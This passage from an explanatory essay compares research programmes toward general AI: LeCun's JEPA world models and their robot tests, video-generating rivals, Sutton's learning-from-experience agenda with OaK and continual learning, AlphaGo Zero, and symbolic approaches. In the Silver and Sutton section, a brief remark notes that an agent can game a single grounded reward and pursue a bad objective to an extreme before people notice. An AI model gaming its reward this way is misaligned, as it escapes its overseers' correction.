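| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

These are good results for 62 hours of robot video, particularly as the robot had no practice at the tasks and never received a reward. But the samples are small. The robot succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts at placing a cup, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%.

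The robot also had a lot of help. For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers gave it three pictures in turn, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, and then in its final position. The program switched pictures on a fixed schedule. This may be why the robot did better at picking up and placing a box than at just grasping one. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before choosing one that worked well.

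Assran and colleagues say that planning without intermediate pictures remains difficult because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length, and errors build up as the model predicts from its own predictions. LeCun's complaint that errors multiply therefore also applies to his own architecture.

V-JEPA 2 also raises a problem for his comparison with a child. The network was trained on at least 60 times as many hours of video as a four-year-old has spent awake, and it still failed to grasp a box three times out of four. The video was low-resolution, and the network could neither touch what it saw nor choose where to look. Those differences may explain the gap, but they again suggest that a child's abilities don't come from the amount of visual data.

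### Smaller models and a proof

V-JEPA 2 needed separate stages of training and a delayed copy of its encoder. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained the encoder and predictor together, directly from pixels, with only two terms in the loss:

$$\lVert\hat s_{t+1}-s_{t+1}\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}.$$

The second term applies LeJEPA's bell-curve test along 1,024 random lines. LeWorldModel has 15 million weights and trains on one graphics processor in a few hours. It compresses each frame into 192 numbers and can plan in less than a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, a world model built on a large pretrained image encoder.

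Maes and colleagues tested LeWorldModel on four simulated tasks. It beat DINO-WM at pushing a block into position and moving a two-jointed arm, but did slightly worse at moving a cube in three dimensions. It came last of the three world models in the simplest environment, where an agent moves between two rooms. The researchers suspect this is because a scene that varies in so few ways doesn't fit a bell curve in 192 dimensions.

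They also checked what the network had learned about physics. In the block-pushing task, a linear formula applied to the 192 numbers gave estimates that had a correlation of 0.99 with the block's position and 0.90 with its angle. They then used an idea from research on infants, who look longer at events that should be impossible. The model's prediction error jumped when an object teleported, but changed much less when an object changed colour. That is a sensible pattern for a world model, but it is a very limited test of physical understanding.

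According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026), David Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero proved in a theoretical paper from May 2026 that LeJEPA can recover quantities describing the true state of the world, such as an object's position and speed, up to a rotation of the coordinates, when those quantities follow a Gaussian distribution. They also proved that no other distribution gives this guarantee within the class of worlds they study.

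In practice, the training data must cover the possible states fairly evenly. In a simulated two-jointed arm, the network recovered the joint angles almost perfectly when the data covered all the arm's positions evenly, with an $R^2$ of about 0.95 (1 would be exact). When the data came from an arm pursuing goals, $R^2$ never exceeded 0.5. This matters for AMI because factory robots mostly make goal-directed movements and rarely move at random. In the same week, LeCun's group published a stress test which found current models of this kind brittle, so they don't yet meet the standard described in the proof.

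Other work from the group tries to correct a world model during use. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes one that adjusts while planning, for instance when an object turns out to weigh less than expected.

AMI itself has produced less. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* reported at the company's launch that investors had valued it at $3.5 billion, although it had no product or research results. LeWorldModel came from universities and a Samsung laboratory, not from AMI. LeCun told the Brown audience that, at best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path to human-level intelligence.

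### A small network beats a large one at something

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026), by LeCun and Balestriero, attracted wide attention in October 2026 for a comparison with language models. The hypothesis is that networks trained on different kinds of data come to represent the world in similar ways. For instance, if two captions are close together in a text network, the images they describe should be close together in a vision network.

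A JEPA with 109 million weights, trained on text, produced representations that matched those of vision networks more closely than the representations of any language model tested, including one 660 times its size. Size helped the language models only a little. With one of the vision networks, the alignment score of the Qwen2.5 family stayed between 0.118 and 0.130 from 7 billion to 32 billion weights, and reached 0.154 at 72 billion.

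Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, quotes an influencer who says LeCun was right. The result supports his view that the training objective matters and that size can't make up for a poor one. But alignment with a vision network doesn't show that a network can do anything physical. The small network also learned from text, and only when the researchers chose the training pairs well. If a network can get this close to the organisation of a visual one by learning from text, that counts against the claim that text is too poor a source.

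### Rivals that generate the scene

Several groups agree with LeCun that text is not enough but think a world model should produce what a camera would see. Eric Xing, who founded the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, compares learning about the world from text to learning to swim from theory. In November 2026, the institute released PAN 2, which takes a scene and a written description of an action and generates a video of what may happen next.

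PAN 2 resembles a JEPA up to a point, as the account by the Emirates' news agency, WAM (2026), makes clear. It predicts how an internal representation of the world will change, but then it also reconstructs the observation:

$$\hat s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t),\qquad \hat o_{t+1}=g(\hat s_{t+1}).$$

Here $\hat o_{t+1}$ is the predicted video, which anyone can compare with what really happens.

Xing and his colleagues object that a JEPA lacks this check. Its own encoder produces the target it predicts, so a low loss may mean that the model has predicted the world well, or that the encoder has dropped whatever was hard to predict. The anti-collapse terms only partly solve this problem, because they force the representations to vary but don't determine which details they keep.

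LeWorldModel gives some support to this worry. A separate network trained to turn the 192 numbers back into pictures recovered the general layout of the scene, but it did not fully recover details such as the angle of the robot's gripper. Unlike a leaf, which is safe to ignore, that angle matters when the robot has to pick something up.

LeCun's side can reasonably reply that its model plans much faster. Assran and colleagues adapted Cosmos, an Nvidia video generator trained on 20 million hours of video, to control the same robot. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds and considered ten times as many candidates. At the limit of 18 actions for a pick-and-place task, planning takes about 5 minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC and more than an hour with Cosmos. Cosmos never completed that task, but the two systems tied at grasping a box, each succeeding 20% of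 the time in the one laboratory where they were compared.

This was apparently the first attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, and the rival system's developers ran it. It shows that planning by generating video took a lot of computation in 2025, but not that generating a picture makes planning worse. A system like PAN 2 could in principle search among its internal states and produce a video only when someone wants to check one of those states.

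LeCun's point about the falling pen is also somewhat weaker than it was. Current video generators draw one possible future at random, as a language model draws a token, instead of averaging all of them, so they can show a single sharp pen falling to the left. Google DeepMind's Genie 4, which appeared in October 2026, generates photorealistic scenes that a user can explore and change by typing. According to The Indian Express, it keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. Google admits that objects can still shift or change, especially in longer sessions.

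Atlas, a model from Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs, focuses on space. It works with text, images, video and 3D data, and ties every picture to a position in three dimensions, which helps it keep a building the same when the camera returns to it. In World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), the model received one photograph of a garden and drew an aerial view with an invented house beside the garden. When given two more photographs, it drew the real buildings. The invented house looks as convincing as the real one, a problem very like the one Chiang complains of in language models.

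Atlas mostly shows a scene from a new position. Moving a camera is an action only in a limited sense, and a system can show the new view perfectly without being able to predict whether a shelf will hold a box. But World Labs also offers a way to turn videos of real places into simulations for robots, where such predictions matter more.

### Robot controllers built on language models

Physical tasks can also test whether learning from text transfers to the world. Developers can build a vision-language-action model by taking a model trained on text and images and training it further on recordings of robots, so that it outputs movements. Gamble describes this as the dominant approach to robotics in 2026, so LeCun is arguing against prevailing practice here too.

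Gamble sees two limits to the approach. The best data come from people operating robots by remote control, so the amount a company can collect depends on how many hours its robots and operators can work. What the model learns is also partly specific to one robot's body. A world model should reduce both problems, because a cup falls the same way whichever arm drops it, and a network can learn that from ordinary video. V-JEPA 2-AC fits this argument, since it needed little robot data.

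But the success rates against Octo are weak evidence about language models. Octo learned mainly from recordings of robots and received its goals in these trials as pictures, so the trials hardly tested what training on text contributes. A fairer comparison is predicting what a person in a kitchen video will do one second later. PlausiVL, which is built on a language model and has 8 billion weights, included the right action among its five guesses 27.6% of the time, averaged over the kinds of action. The smallest V-JEPA 2 model, with 300 million weights, did so 32.7% of the time, and the best one 39.7%.

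Training on video therefore seems to work better than training on text for this kind of prediction, at least when compared with the language models of 2024. None of these comparisons includes a controller built on a language model from 2026. The larger robot companies now use both approaches. Generalist, for example, combines ideas from world models and vision-language-action models, and trains on roughly 500,000 hours of recordings from devices people wear while doing everyday tasks.

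Assran and colleagues also combined the approaches by connecting their video encoder to a language model. The combined system set records on several video question-answering tests for systems with about 8 billion weights. The encoder had never trained on text, so the language model could evidently use a description of the world it had not helped create.

LeCun would be happy with that arrangement, because he expects language to serve as an interface to a system that does the thinking. Google DeepMind has tried the opposite division of labour in a research experiment. Its language model Gemini 4 Argon broke robot tasks into steps, and Genie 4 simulated each step. The Indian Express reported no success rates, so the experiment is a proof of concept at most. But if systems like this work on real robots, the model that learned mostly from text will be doing the planning, which LeCun says it can't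 do.

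## The view that intelligence must be learned from experience

V-JEPA 2 learned almost entirely from video, and language models learn from text. Neither learns by acting and observing the results, which Richard Sutton, who received the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, considers the core of intelligence. His essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argues that methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Sutton expects language models to be among the methods that are beaten, although many people read the essay as a case for making them ever larger.

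### A predictor without a goal

In his 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton started from the definition of intelligence given by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Patel answered that a language model has the goal of predicting the next token. Sutton said this doesn't count as a goal, because predicting a token has no effect on which token comes.

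janus used the same fact to argue that a base model isn't an agent. Sutton's conclusion is harsher because his definition leaves no room for intelligence without goals. Someone who thinks that working out the culprit in a detective novel takes intelligence, whatever the reader wants, will reject the definition and can ignore this part of the argument.

Sutton's next point is that a language model predicts what a person would say, which is different from predicting what will happen. People have a model of the world, and the network mimics people. This is too simple as a description of the corpus, since the next token in a tide table or a server log records something that happened. It is more convincing about the effects of actions. Suppose that doctors give a strong drug mainly to their sickest patients. Their notes will show that people who took it died more often, and a network trained on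 the notes will predict more deaths after the drug even if the drug saves lives. A learner that could give the drug to some patients at random would find out what it does. (A language model can also read reports of such trials, so it can learn some of these effects second-hand.)

Patel objected that one can ask a model how a user is likely to respond. Sutton agreed that the model would answer, but said it has no prediction in any serious sense, because it won't be surprised by a different response and won't change. Patel pointed to models that begin a mathematics problem one way, abandon that approach as wrong and start again. He also asked whether next-token prediction isn't already a process of predicting and then updating on the surprise. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world will do in response.

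They seem to be talking about different stages. During pretraining, surprise changes the weights. After release, the weights normally stay fixed and only the context changes. That can still alter the model's predictions a great deal, as the misplaced apostrophe did in the Canberra example, but the change disappears when the conversation ends. So Sutton is right that a released model doesn't learn lasting lessons from its surprises, though he overstates the point when he says it makes no change at all.

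Patel's best example was the Mathematical Olympiad models, which apparently had the goal of getting problems right, and he asked why the same method couldn't work elsewhere. Sutton answered that mathematics is different because it consists of working out the consequences of assumptions, which is close to ordinary planning. In mathematics a system can have the goal of finding a proof, he said, but the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned.

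LeCun makes much the same exception. It is a large concession, because if a language model can acquire a goal by training on results, then starting from text didn't prevent it from having one. Software also doesn't fit neatly into Sutton's division, since an agent repairing an unfamiliar server can't deduce how the machine will respond and has to run a command to find out.

Sutton told Patel that there is never any reason why starting from human knowledge has to be bad, but that in practice it has always turned out badly. He also called the bitter lesson an observation about 70 years of history that need not hold for the next 70. His forecast is therefore a reasonable bet that the pattern will continue, which is considerably weaker than the claim that language models are the wrong place to start.

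### Squirrels, infants and songbirds

Sutton also argues from how animals learn. He says that they learn by prediction and by trial and error, that none of their basic learning processes is imitation, and that nobody gives an infant examples of how to move its eyes or wave its arms. When Patel suggested that children begin by copying people, Sutton answered, "No, of course not." Children start school much later, and animals such as squirrels do without it.

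For the first months of life, the evidence mostly supports him. In 1977, Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies two or three weeks old stuck out their tongues after an adult did. But in a 2016 study, Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues followed 106 babies through their first nine weeks and found no sign that the babies imitated any of 11 gestures. Meltzoff disputes their methods, so the question isn't fully settled.

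The claim is wrong for children in their second year. In a 1988 experiment, Meltzoff showed 14-month-olds an adult who leaned forward and touched a panel with the forehead to light it up. A week later, two thirds of the babies did the same, while no baby who hadn't seen the demonstration did. In a 2002 variation by György Gergely and colleagues, most babies copied the movement if the adult's hands had been free, but only about a fifth did if the adult had been using both hands to hold a blanket. The babies seem to have taken into account why the adult used her head.

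Some other animals also learn by imitation. A young male zebra finch memorises an adult's song and practises for weeks until his own resembles it. A male that grows up without hearing an adult sing develops an abnormal song.

The finch also suggests that Sutton is partly right, in that animals seem rarely to learn from a teacher who supplies the exact action. The finch knows how the song should sound, but nobody shows it which muscles to use, so it has to find the movements by trial and error. A language model has an easier task, because its corpus contains the exact tokens it has to produce. The finch still gets its target song from another bird, though, which is enough to support Patel's view that imitation guides learning.

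Patel wanted to know what makes humans special, since no other animal can go to the moon or make semiconductors. Sutton replied that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. He accepted Henrich's account of seal hunting, but called the learning it describes a small thing on top of what people share with other animals. Experiments on infants can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what needs explaining.

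### Learning from a stream

Sutton's alternative is an agent that lives in one continuous stream of sensation, action and reward. It tries to increase the total reward still to come, usually with later rewards counted for less:

$$G_t=r_{t+1}+\gamma r_{t+2}+\gamma^2 r_{t+3}+\cdots,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at time $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1. Everything the agent knows is a claim about the stream, such as what usually follows what, so it can test that knowledge against what happens next.

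Rewards may be very rare. Patel gave the example of a start-up company that pays its founder only after ten years. Sutton's answer is temporal-difference learning, a method he invented. The agent learns a value function $V(s)$, an estimate of the total future reward from state $s$, and after every step it computes

$$\delta_t=r_{t+1}+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

Suppose a chess program rates its chance of winning at 50%, captures a bishop, and then rates it at 70%. The program has received no reward yet, but with $\gamma=1$ the error $\delta_t$ is 0.2, which immediately strengthens its tendency to make the move that led to the capture. A company founder can learn from a first customer in the same way.

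Patel doubted that such a thin signal could teach an agent everything a new employee picks up about clients and colleagues. Sutton replied that most of the learning doesn't come from reward. His agent has four parts: a policy that chooses actions, the value function, a perception component that summarises the current situation, and a transition model that predicts what each action will lead to. The transition model learns from everything the agent senses. This is a good reply, but it means that much of the agent's learning is prediction, as pretraining is. The agent differs from a pretrained language model in what it predicts and in learning from data that its own actions produced.

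In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose a research programme based on these ideas. David Silver played a central role in AlphaGo and its successors at DeepMind. He and Sutton argue that high-quality human data is running out in fields such as mathematics and science, and that by definition it doesn't contain new theorems or technologies. They argue that experience has no such limit, because an agent produces better data as it gets stronger.

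Silver and Sutton are particularly concerned with where rewards come from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a person judges an answer before anyone has acted on it. An expert who rates a cake recipe by reading it can't reward a good recipe that looks wrong to them. If someone bakes the cake and reports how it tastes, the reward reflects the result of following the recipe. Silver and Sutton call this a grounded reward. A health assistant's rewards could be based on a person's resting heart rate, sleep and activity over many months, and a language tutor's on exam results.

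A single measure of this kind is easy to game. Silver and Sutton propose a second network that combines the signals into one reward according to the user's goal, and adjusts the combination when the user is dissatisfied. People could then correct a bad objective gradually, before the agent pursued it to an extreme. Silver and Sutton admit that this doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Their proposal also seems to depend on people noticing the problem in time, which is hard when the agent is better than they are at the task.

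The paper is more favorable to language models than Sutton was in the interview. It presents DeepSeek's reinforcement learning on language models as early evidence for the new era and, in a footnote, counts adaptation within the context as a way of learning from experience. Another example, DeepMind's AlphaProof, used imitation followed by trial and error, the combination Patel was defending. It first learned from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker.

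### How OaK builds its own abstractions

An agent in a stream makes many small decisions every second but has to plan over hours or years. Sutton's design for connecting these timescales is OaK, short for options and knowledge. An option is a way of behaving that lasts until some condition holds. Lecture notes from McGill University (2025) define an option by the states in which the agent can begin it, the policy the agent follows until it stops, and the probability of stopping in each state. In their example, a robot with nothing in front of it drives forward until it gets too close to an object.

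MIT CSAIL's abstract for a lecture on OaK lists five steps. Imagine a robot that delivers parcels in an office building.

1. The agent creates a new feature, a signal computed from what it senses. The robot might come to detect whether a door is open.
2. It sets itself the subproblem of achieving that feature, in this case getting a closed door open.
3. It learns to solve the subproblem by trial and error. The solution is an option, which here runs from reaching for the handle to standing in front of an open doorway.
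4. It learns a transition model of the option, which predicts where the option will end and how much reward the agent will collect on the way.
5. It plans with these models, treating "open the door" as a single step.

In the standard mathematics of options, the planner computes

$$V(s)=\max_{\omega}\Big[r_\omega(s)+\sum_{s'}p_\omega(s'\mid s)\,V(s')\Big].$$

Here $r_\omega(s)$ is the reward the agent expects while option $\omega$ runs from state $s$, and $p_\omega(s'\mid s)$ is the probability that the option ends in $s'$, multiplied by $\gamma$ for each time step the option takes.

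This could greatly reduce search. If opening a door takes 160 motor commands, with ten choices for each, there are $10^{160}$ possible sequences. A robot that plans three steps ahead with five options has only 125 plans to compare. The new options can also produce new features, such as being in the storeroom, and the cycle repeats at a higher level. LeCun wants a hierarchy too, but OaK is meant to invent its own subgoals while it acts.

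All of OaK's components learn continually. Each weight has its own step size, which controls how far the weight moves in response to an error. According to *The Oak Architecture*, an abstract for a 2025 NeurIPS talk, the agent also learns these step sizes, using online cross-validation. Roughly, the agent increases a weight's step size when earlier changes to that weight have helped it predict new data.

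Sutton calls OaK a vision in the abstract's subtitle, which seems accurate. Its first step is already very hard, because nearly any signal could be a feature and few are worth pursuing. OaK's features also have to carry over from one situation to another to be useful, and Sutton told Patel that nobody has good methods for this. He said that when current networks generalise well, it is because researchers kept adjusting them until they did.

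### Networks that stop learning

OaK also needs networks that can keep learning for years. Sutton regards this as unavoidable because the world is so much larger than any agent that nobody can teach the agent everything in advance. He calls this the big world hypothesis. An assistant, for example, has to learn what its particular client likes, which isn't in any corpus.

Ordinary networks are bad at such learning in two ways: new training destroys old knowledge (catastrophic forgetting), and the network gradually becomes unable to learn new things (loss of plasticity). Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, studied the second problem in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024).

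Researchers took 1,000 kinds of object from ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, and trained a network to tell two kinds apart, such as cats and houses. They trained it with 250 passes through 1,200 images and tested it on 200 others. They repeated this with the same network on thousands of different pairs. On early pairs, the network got up to 88% of the test images right. By the 2,000th pair, it did about as badly as a linear network, the simplest kind, and with some settings it did worse. The pairs weren't getting harder, so the network must have been losing its ability to learn.

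A larger network, with 18 layers, learned to recognise 100 kinds of object, adding five at a time. At first its earlier training helped. After 40 kinds, it began to fall behind a new network trained from scratch on the same images, and by the end it was 5% less accurate.

In the most dramatic failure, a simulated ant learned to walk using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method also used on language models. Its performance improved for about 3 million time steps and then collapsed, although its surroundings had not changed. After 20 million steps, it failed in every episode. Most of the units in its network had become dormant and no longer contributed anything.

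The proposed remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces the least useful units while training continues. It keeps a running score $u_i$ for every unit $i$:

$$u_i\leftarrow 0.99\,u_i+0.01\,|h_i|\sum_k|w_{ik}|,$$

where $h_i$ is the unit's output and $w_{ik}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $k$ in the next layer. A unit scores low if it is usually silent or if the next layer hardly uses it. Every so often, the program gives the lowest-scoring unit fresh random input weights and sets its output weights to zero, so the replacement doesn't disturb what the network already does. New units get some protection from replacement while they become useful. In the 18-layer network, the last layer replaced about one of its 512 units every 200 updates. This removed the loss of plasticity there, and the ant kept improving throughout the experiment when the researchers combined the method with a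 slight penalty on large weights.

The experiments are careful, and the ImageNet results are averaged over 30 runs. Dohare and colleagues conclude that gradient descent is not enough and that lasting learning needs a random component. That seems slightly too strong for the ImageNet test, in which the penalty on large weights alone let the network keep improving for at least 5,000 tasks. Developers commonly use such a penalty when they train language models. However, the 18-layer network lost plasticity despite having one, and the penalty alone kept the ant's weights too small for it to stick to good behaviour.

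None of these networks was a language model, since Dohare and colleagues judged a systematic study of such models too expensive. In another test, with scrambled images of handwritten digits, smaller networks lost the most plasticity, though even the largest lost some. Because language models are larger, they may take longer to lose plasticity, but these results don't show how much longer.

For language models, forgetting has been the more pressing problem. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and checked how well it still answered older questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89% when they fine-tuned all the weights, by 71% with a popular method that trains a small set of added weights, and by 11% when they updated only the entries in a large internal memory that the new facts used most. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal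 found in *RL's Razor* (2025) that reinforcement learning makes a model forget less than supervised fine-tuning does for the same gain on a new task. They attribute this to training on the model's own attempts, which keeps the model closer to where it started. The result supports Sutton's preference for experience, but the models had already been trained on text.

Neither result amounts to an assistant that learns on the job for years. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a critical commentary, proposes that a whole system can learn continually even if its language model doesn't. For example, an assistant could keep notes on what its client likes and read them before each task. Patel has suggested going further by using reinforcement learning to teach a model when to fine-tune itself on what it has seen. Notes work well for a client's preferences but are less promising for a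 skill such as judging how a negotiation is going, because practice has to change how the system perceives the situation.

### Go without human games

AlphaGo Zero, which Silver and colleagues described in 2017, is the result that gives this view most of its confidence. It knew the rules of Go and began with random moves. Its network takes in a board position and outputs a probability $p(a)$ for each move $a$ and an estimate $v$ of who will win. Before every move, a search program uses the network to explore possible continuations and produces a better set of probabilities, $\pi(a)$. After the game, whose result is $z=1$ for a win and $-1$ for a loss, training lowers

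$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a),$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. The second term is the same cross-entropy loss that language models use in pretraining. AlphaGo Zero also learns by imitation, in a sense, but what it imitates is its own search, which improves as the network does. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0.

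The researchers also trained a network of the same design on the moves of human experts. It predicted expert moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero, trained by self-play, beat it within the first day of training. So in Go, one network can have a lower loss on human moves than another and still play worse. But this comparison is with pure imitation, so it doesn't show that starting from human games does lasting harm. The original AlphaGo did start from them, and it was already superhuman.

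Unlike most of life, Go has rules that provide a perfect simulator and determine who has won. A later DeepMind program, MuZero, learned to plan without being told the rules, but it could still practise in games that run quickly on a computer. If each of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million training games had taken a day, playing them one after another would have taken over 13,000 years. A drug trial takes far longer than a day and can hurt people. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents of this kind never moved from closed problems with one clear reward to open-ended ones, and that language models took over partly for this reason. They also say that waiting for physical feedback might slow AI that improves itself, and by the same reasoning it will slow their own method.

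They answer that agents can now act in the real digital world, use many real signals as rewards, and rehearse in a learned world model. This looks plausible for software, where a trial may take seconds and a mistake can often be undone. In medicine or politics, trials are scarce and the world model would have to make up for that, but an agent that plans with a poor model will find plans that work only in the model.

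Patel relayed the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that DeepMind had to train MuZero separately for each game. Sutton answered that DeepMind wasn't trying to build a single agent for all of them, and that for a general agent, chess and Atari would be different situations it encounters. That may be true, but in that case the great successes of learning from experience are not evidence that it produces general ability. Language models do transfer knowledge across a wide range of subjects, though Sutton suspects they have seen most of it before.

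### Two companies

Silver left DeepMind to build Ineffable Intelligence in London. He compares human data to a fossil fuel, which is convenient but will run out, and experience to a renewable one. Patel used the same comparison to defend pretraining. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, two partners at the investment firm Sequoia, describes the planned system as a "superlearner" that discovers everything through its own actions, with no pretraining and no imitation. As investors, they have an interest in making the plan sound promising.

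In June, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that the company had chosen Google's data centres and Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors. By September, Fortune (2026) was describing a hiring spree at the company as part of a wave of departures from DeepMind to rival companies.

Huang and Lin expect a superlearner to be able to rediscover language. It could perhaps invent a language, but it couldn't learn English alone, because English words are conventions among particular people. To talk to us, it would have to encounter English speakers or their writing. Silver and Sutton allow for this, noting that a dog learns entirely from experience and that people are part of that experience. So a system meant for people to use can't exclude human data entirely, and its designers can only choose when to introduce it.

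Sutton founded Oak Lab in Toronto in July 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed. Both had worked at Keen Technologies, game programmer John Carmack's AI company. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports that he called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they need fundamentally new ideas. Oak Lab aims to build a network with a trillion weights that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

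Ineffable and Oak Lab may disagree about simulators. According to Huang and Lin, Ineffable's agent will learn in a world built to teach it. Oak Lab's founders argue in Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that the real world is vastly more complex than any simulator and that synthetic data is "a big mistake". If they are right, an agent trained in a simulator will still have a lot to learn when it enters the real world.

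The episode's summary also reports that Sutton thinks language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. The figure is an opinion, though it may reflect the four parts of his agent. It is more generous than his remark to Patel a year earlier that language is a small veneer on the surface of what people share with squirrels.

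## The view that intelligence needs explicit symbols and programs

Sutton and LeCun disagree about much, but both want machines to learn nearly all their knowledge. According to Scientific American, Sutton thinks that adding a hand-made symbolic part to today's AI is "probably a mistake", and LeCun has called such hybrids "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn.

Gary Marcus, François Chollet and Ben Goertzel argue that intelligence needs explicit symbols and programs. A symbol here is a discrete item, such as a number, a name or a variable, that a program handles by exact rules. Marcus wants to combine neural networks with rules and stored facts. Chollet, a software engineer who designed the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, wants a neural network to guide a search for short programs. Goertzel, who popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), wants many methods to work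 on one shared store of knowledge.

### A rule learned from even numbers

Marcus has used a version of this example since the 1990s. A simple network with four inputs and four outputs is trained to copy four-digit binary numbers. The training examples are all even numbers, such as 0010, 0100 and 1010, which end in 0. The network is then given 0111.

A person who has seen a few of these pairs will usually guess that the answer is 0111. The simple network answers 0110. During training, the weight from input $i$ to output $j$ changes by

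$$\Delta w_{ij}=-\eta\,\delta_j\,x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the input digit, $\delta_j$ is the error at the output and $\eta$ is the step size. The last input digit was always 0, so the weights attached to it never changed. The last output was only ever trained towards 0, and it stays there.

A program that contains the instruction $f(x)=x$ copies every number correctly, because $x$ is a variable that can stand for any number. Marcus says neural networks don't guarantee this kind of generalisation, however well they do on examples like those in their training data.

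"Copy three digits, then write 0" fits the even numbers just as well, though, and the network lacks a person's preference for the simpler rule. A network that used the same weights at every position would copy the last digit too, because it would have learned to copy from the other three. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls such remedies auxiliary hypotheses, meaning that a designer can add them but nothing about neural networks in general requires them. The example is therefore good evidence that networks aren't guaranteed to learn the rule a person would, but since any current assistant will copy 0111, it is poor evidence about what a large network can do.

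Marcus wants to combine symbols with neural networks rather than go back to symbols alone. Companies tried symbols alone in the 1980s, when they built expert systems, which stored a specialist's knowledge as hand-written rules. According to Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), a column on Marcus's views, these systems saved one computer maker tens of millions of dollars a year. But someone had to enter every rule, and the systems broke down when something unforeseen happened. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, argue for using networks to recognise patterns and symbols to reason reliably. They admit that this approach is a "broad church" with many possible designs.

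DeepMind's AlphaProof combines a language model, which proposes the steps of a proof in the formal language Lean, with a separate program that checks each step against the rules of logic. The model can make any number of bad suggestions without a false step getting into the finished proof. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers, $2m$ and $2n$, is even, the system has to find a whole number $k$ for which $2m+2n=2k$. The checker would reject the suggestion $k=mn$ but accept $k=m+n$.

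Silver and Sutton count AlphaProof as a success for learning from experience, because it improved by trial and error. Marcus can also count it as support for explicit symbols, because the guarantee that its proofs are correct comes from a symbolic checker that learned nothing. But the checker can't verify that the formal statement matches the intended question, and no such checker exists for questions like whether a patient should have an operation.

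### Searching for a program

Chollet's proposal starts from a definition. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Much simplified, his formula is

$$\text{intelligence}\approx\underset{\text{tasks}}{\text{average}}\ \frac{\text{skill}\times\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}.$$

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task differs from what the system has already encountered. Priors are the knowledge it starts with, and experience is the practice it gets. By these criteria, AlphaGo Zero is extremely skilled but not very intelligent, because it needed millions of games to master Go.

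*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to this kind of efficiency, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence. That seems fair, since a doctor who took thirty years to become a superb diagnostician is surely using intelligence, even though she learned slowly.

On Chollet's view, a system facing a new problem should write itself a small program that solves it. Take an invented puzzle in which each number stands for a colour and 0 is the background. There are two examples:

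$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\1&0&0\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}0&0&2\\0&0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad
\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&1&0\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}0&2&0\\0&2&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The system has a library of simple operations, such as mirroring a grid, rotating it or changing one colour to another. It could solve the puzzle as follows.

1. A network takes in the examples and gives each operation a probability. Every 1 has become a 2 and the shapes have changed sides, so recolouring, mirroring and rotating all score highly.
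2. The search tries "rotate by half a turn, then change 1 to 2". This reproduces the first example exactly but puts the second one upside down, so the search rejects it.
3. It tries "mirror left to right, then change 1 to 2", which reproduces both examples.
4. It runs this program on the test grid:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}0&2&2\\2&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The network keeps the search manageable. With 20 operations, there are about $10^{13}$ programs of ten steps. If the network narrows the choice to three operations at each step, 59,049 remain. The check is exact, so a bad guess from the network wastes time but can't cause a program that fails the examples to be accepted.

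A program can fit every example and still be wrong. "Mirror, then change every colour to 2" also fits both examples, but would give a different answer if the test grid contained a 3. Because more than one program can fit, a system needs some preference among them, usually for the shortest. The search also can't find a program that needs an operation missing from its library, unless it can build that operation from the ones it has.

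### One store for many methods

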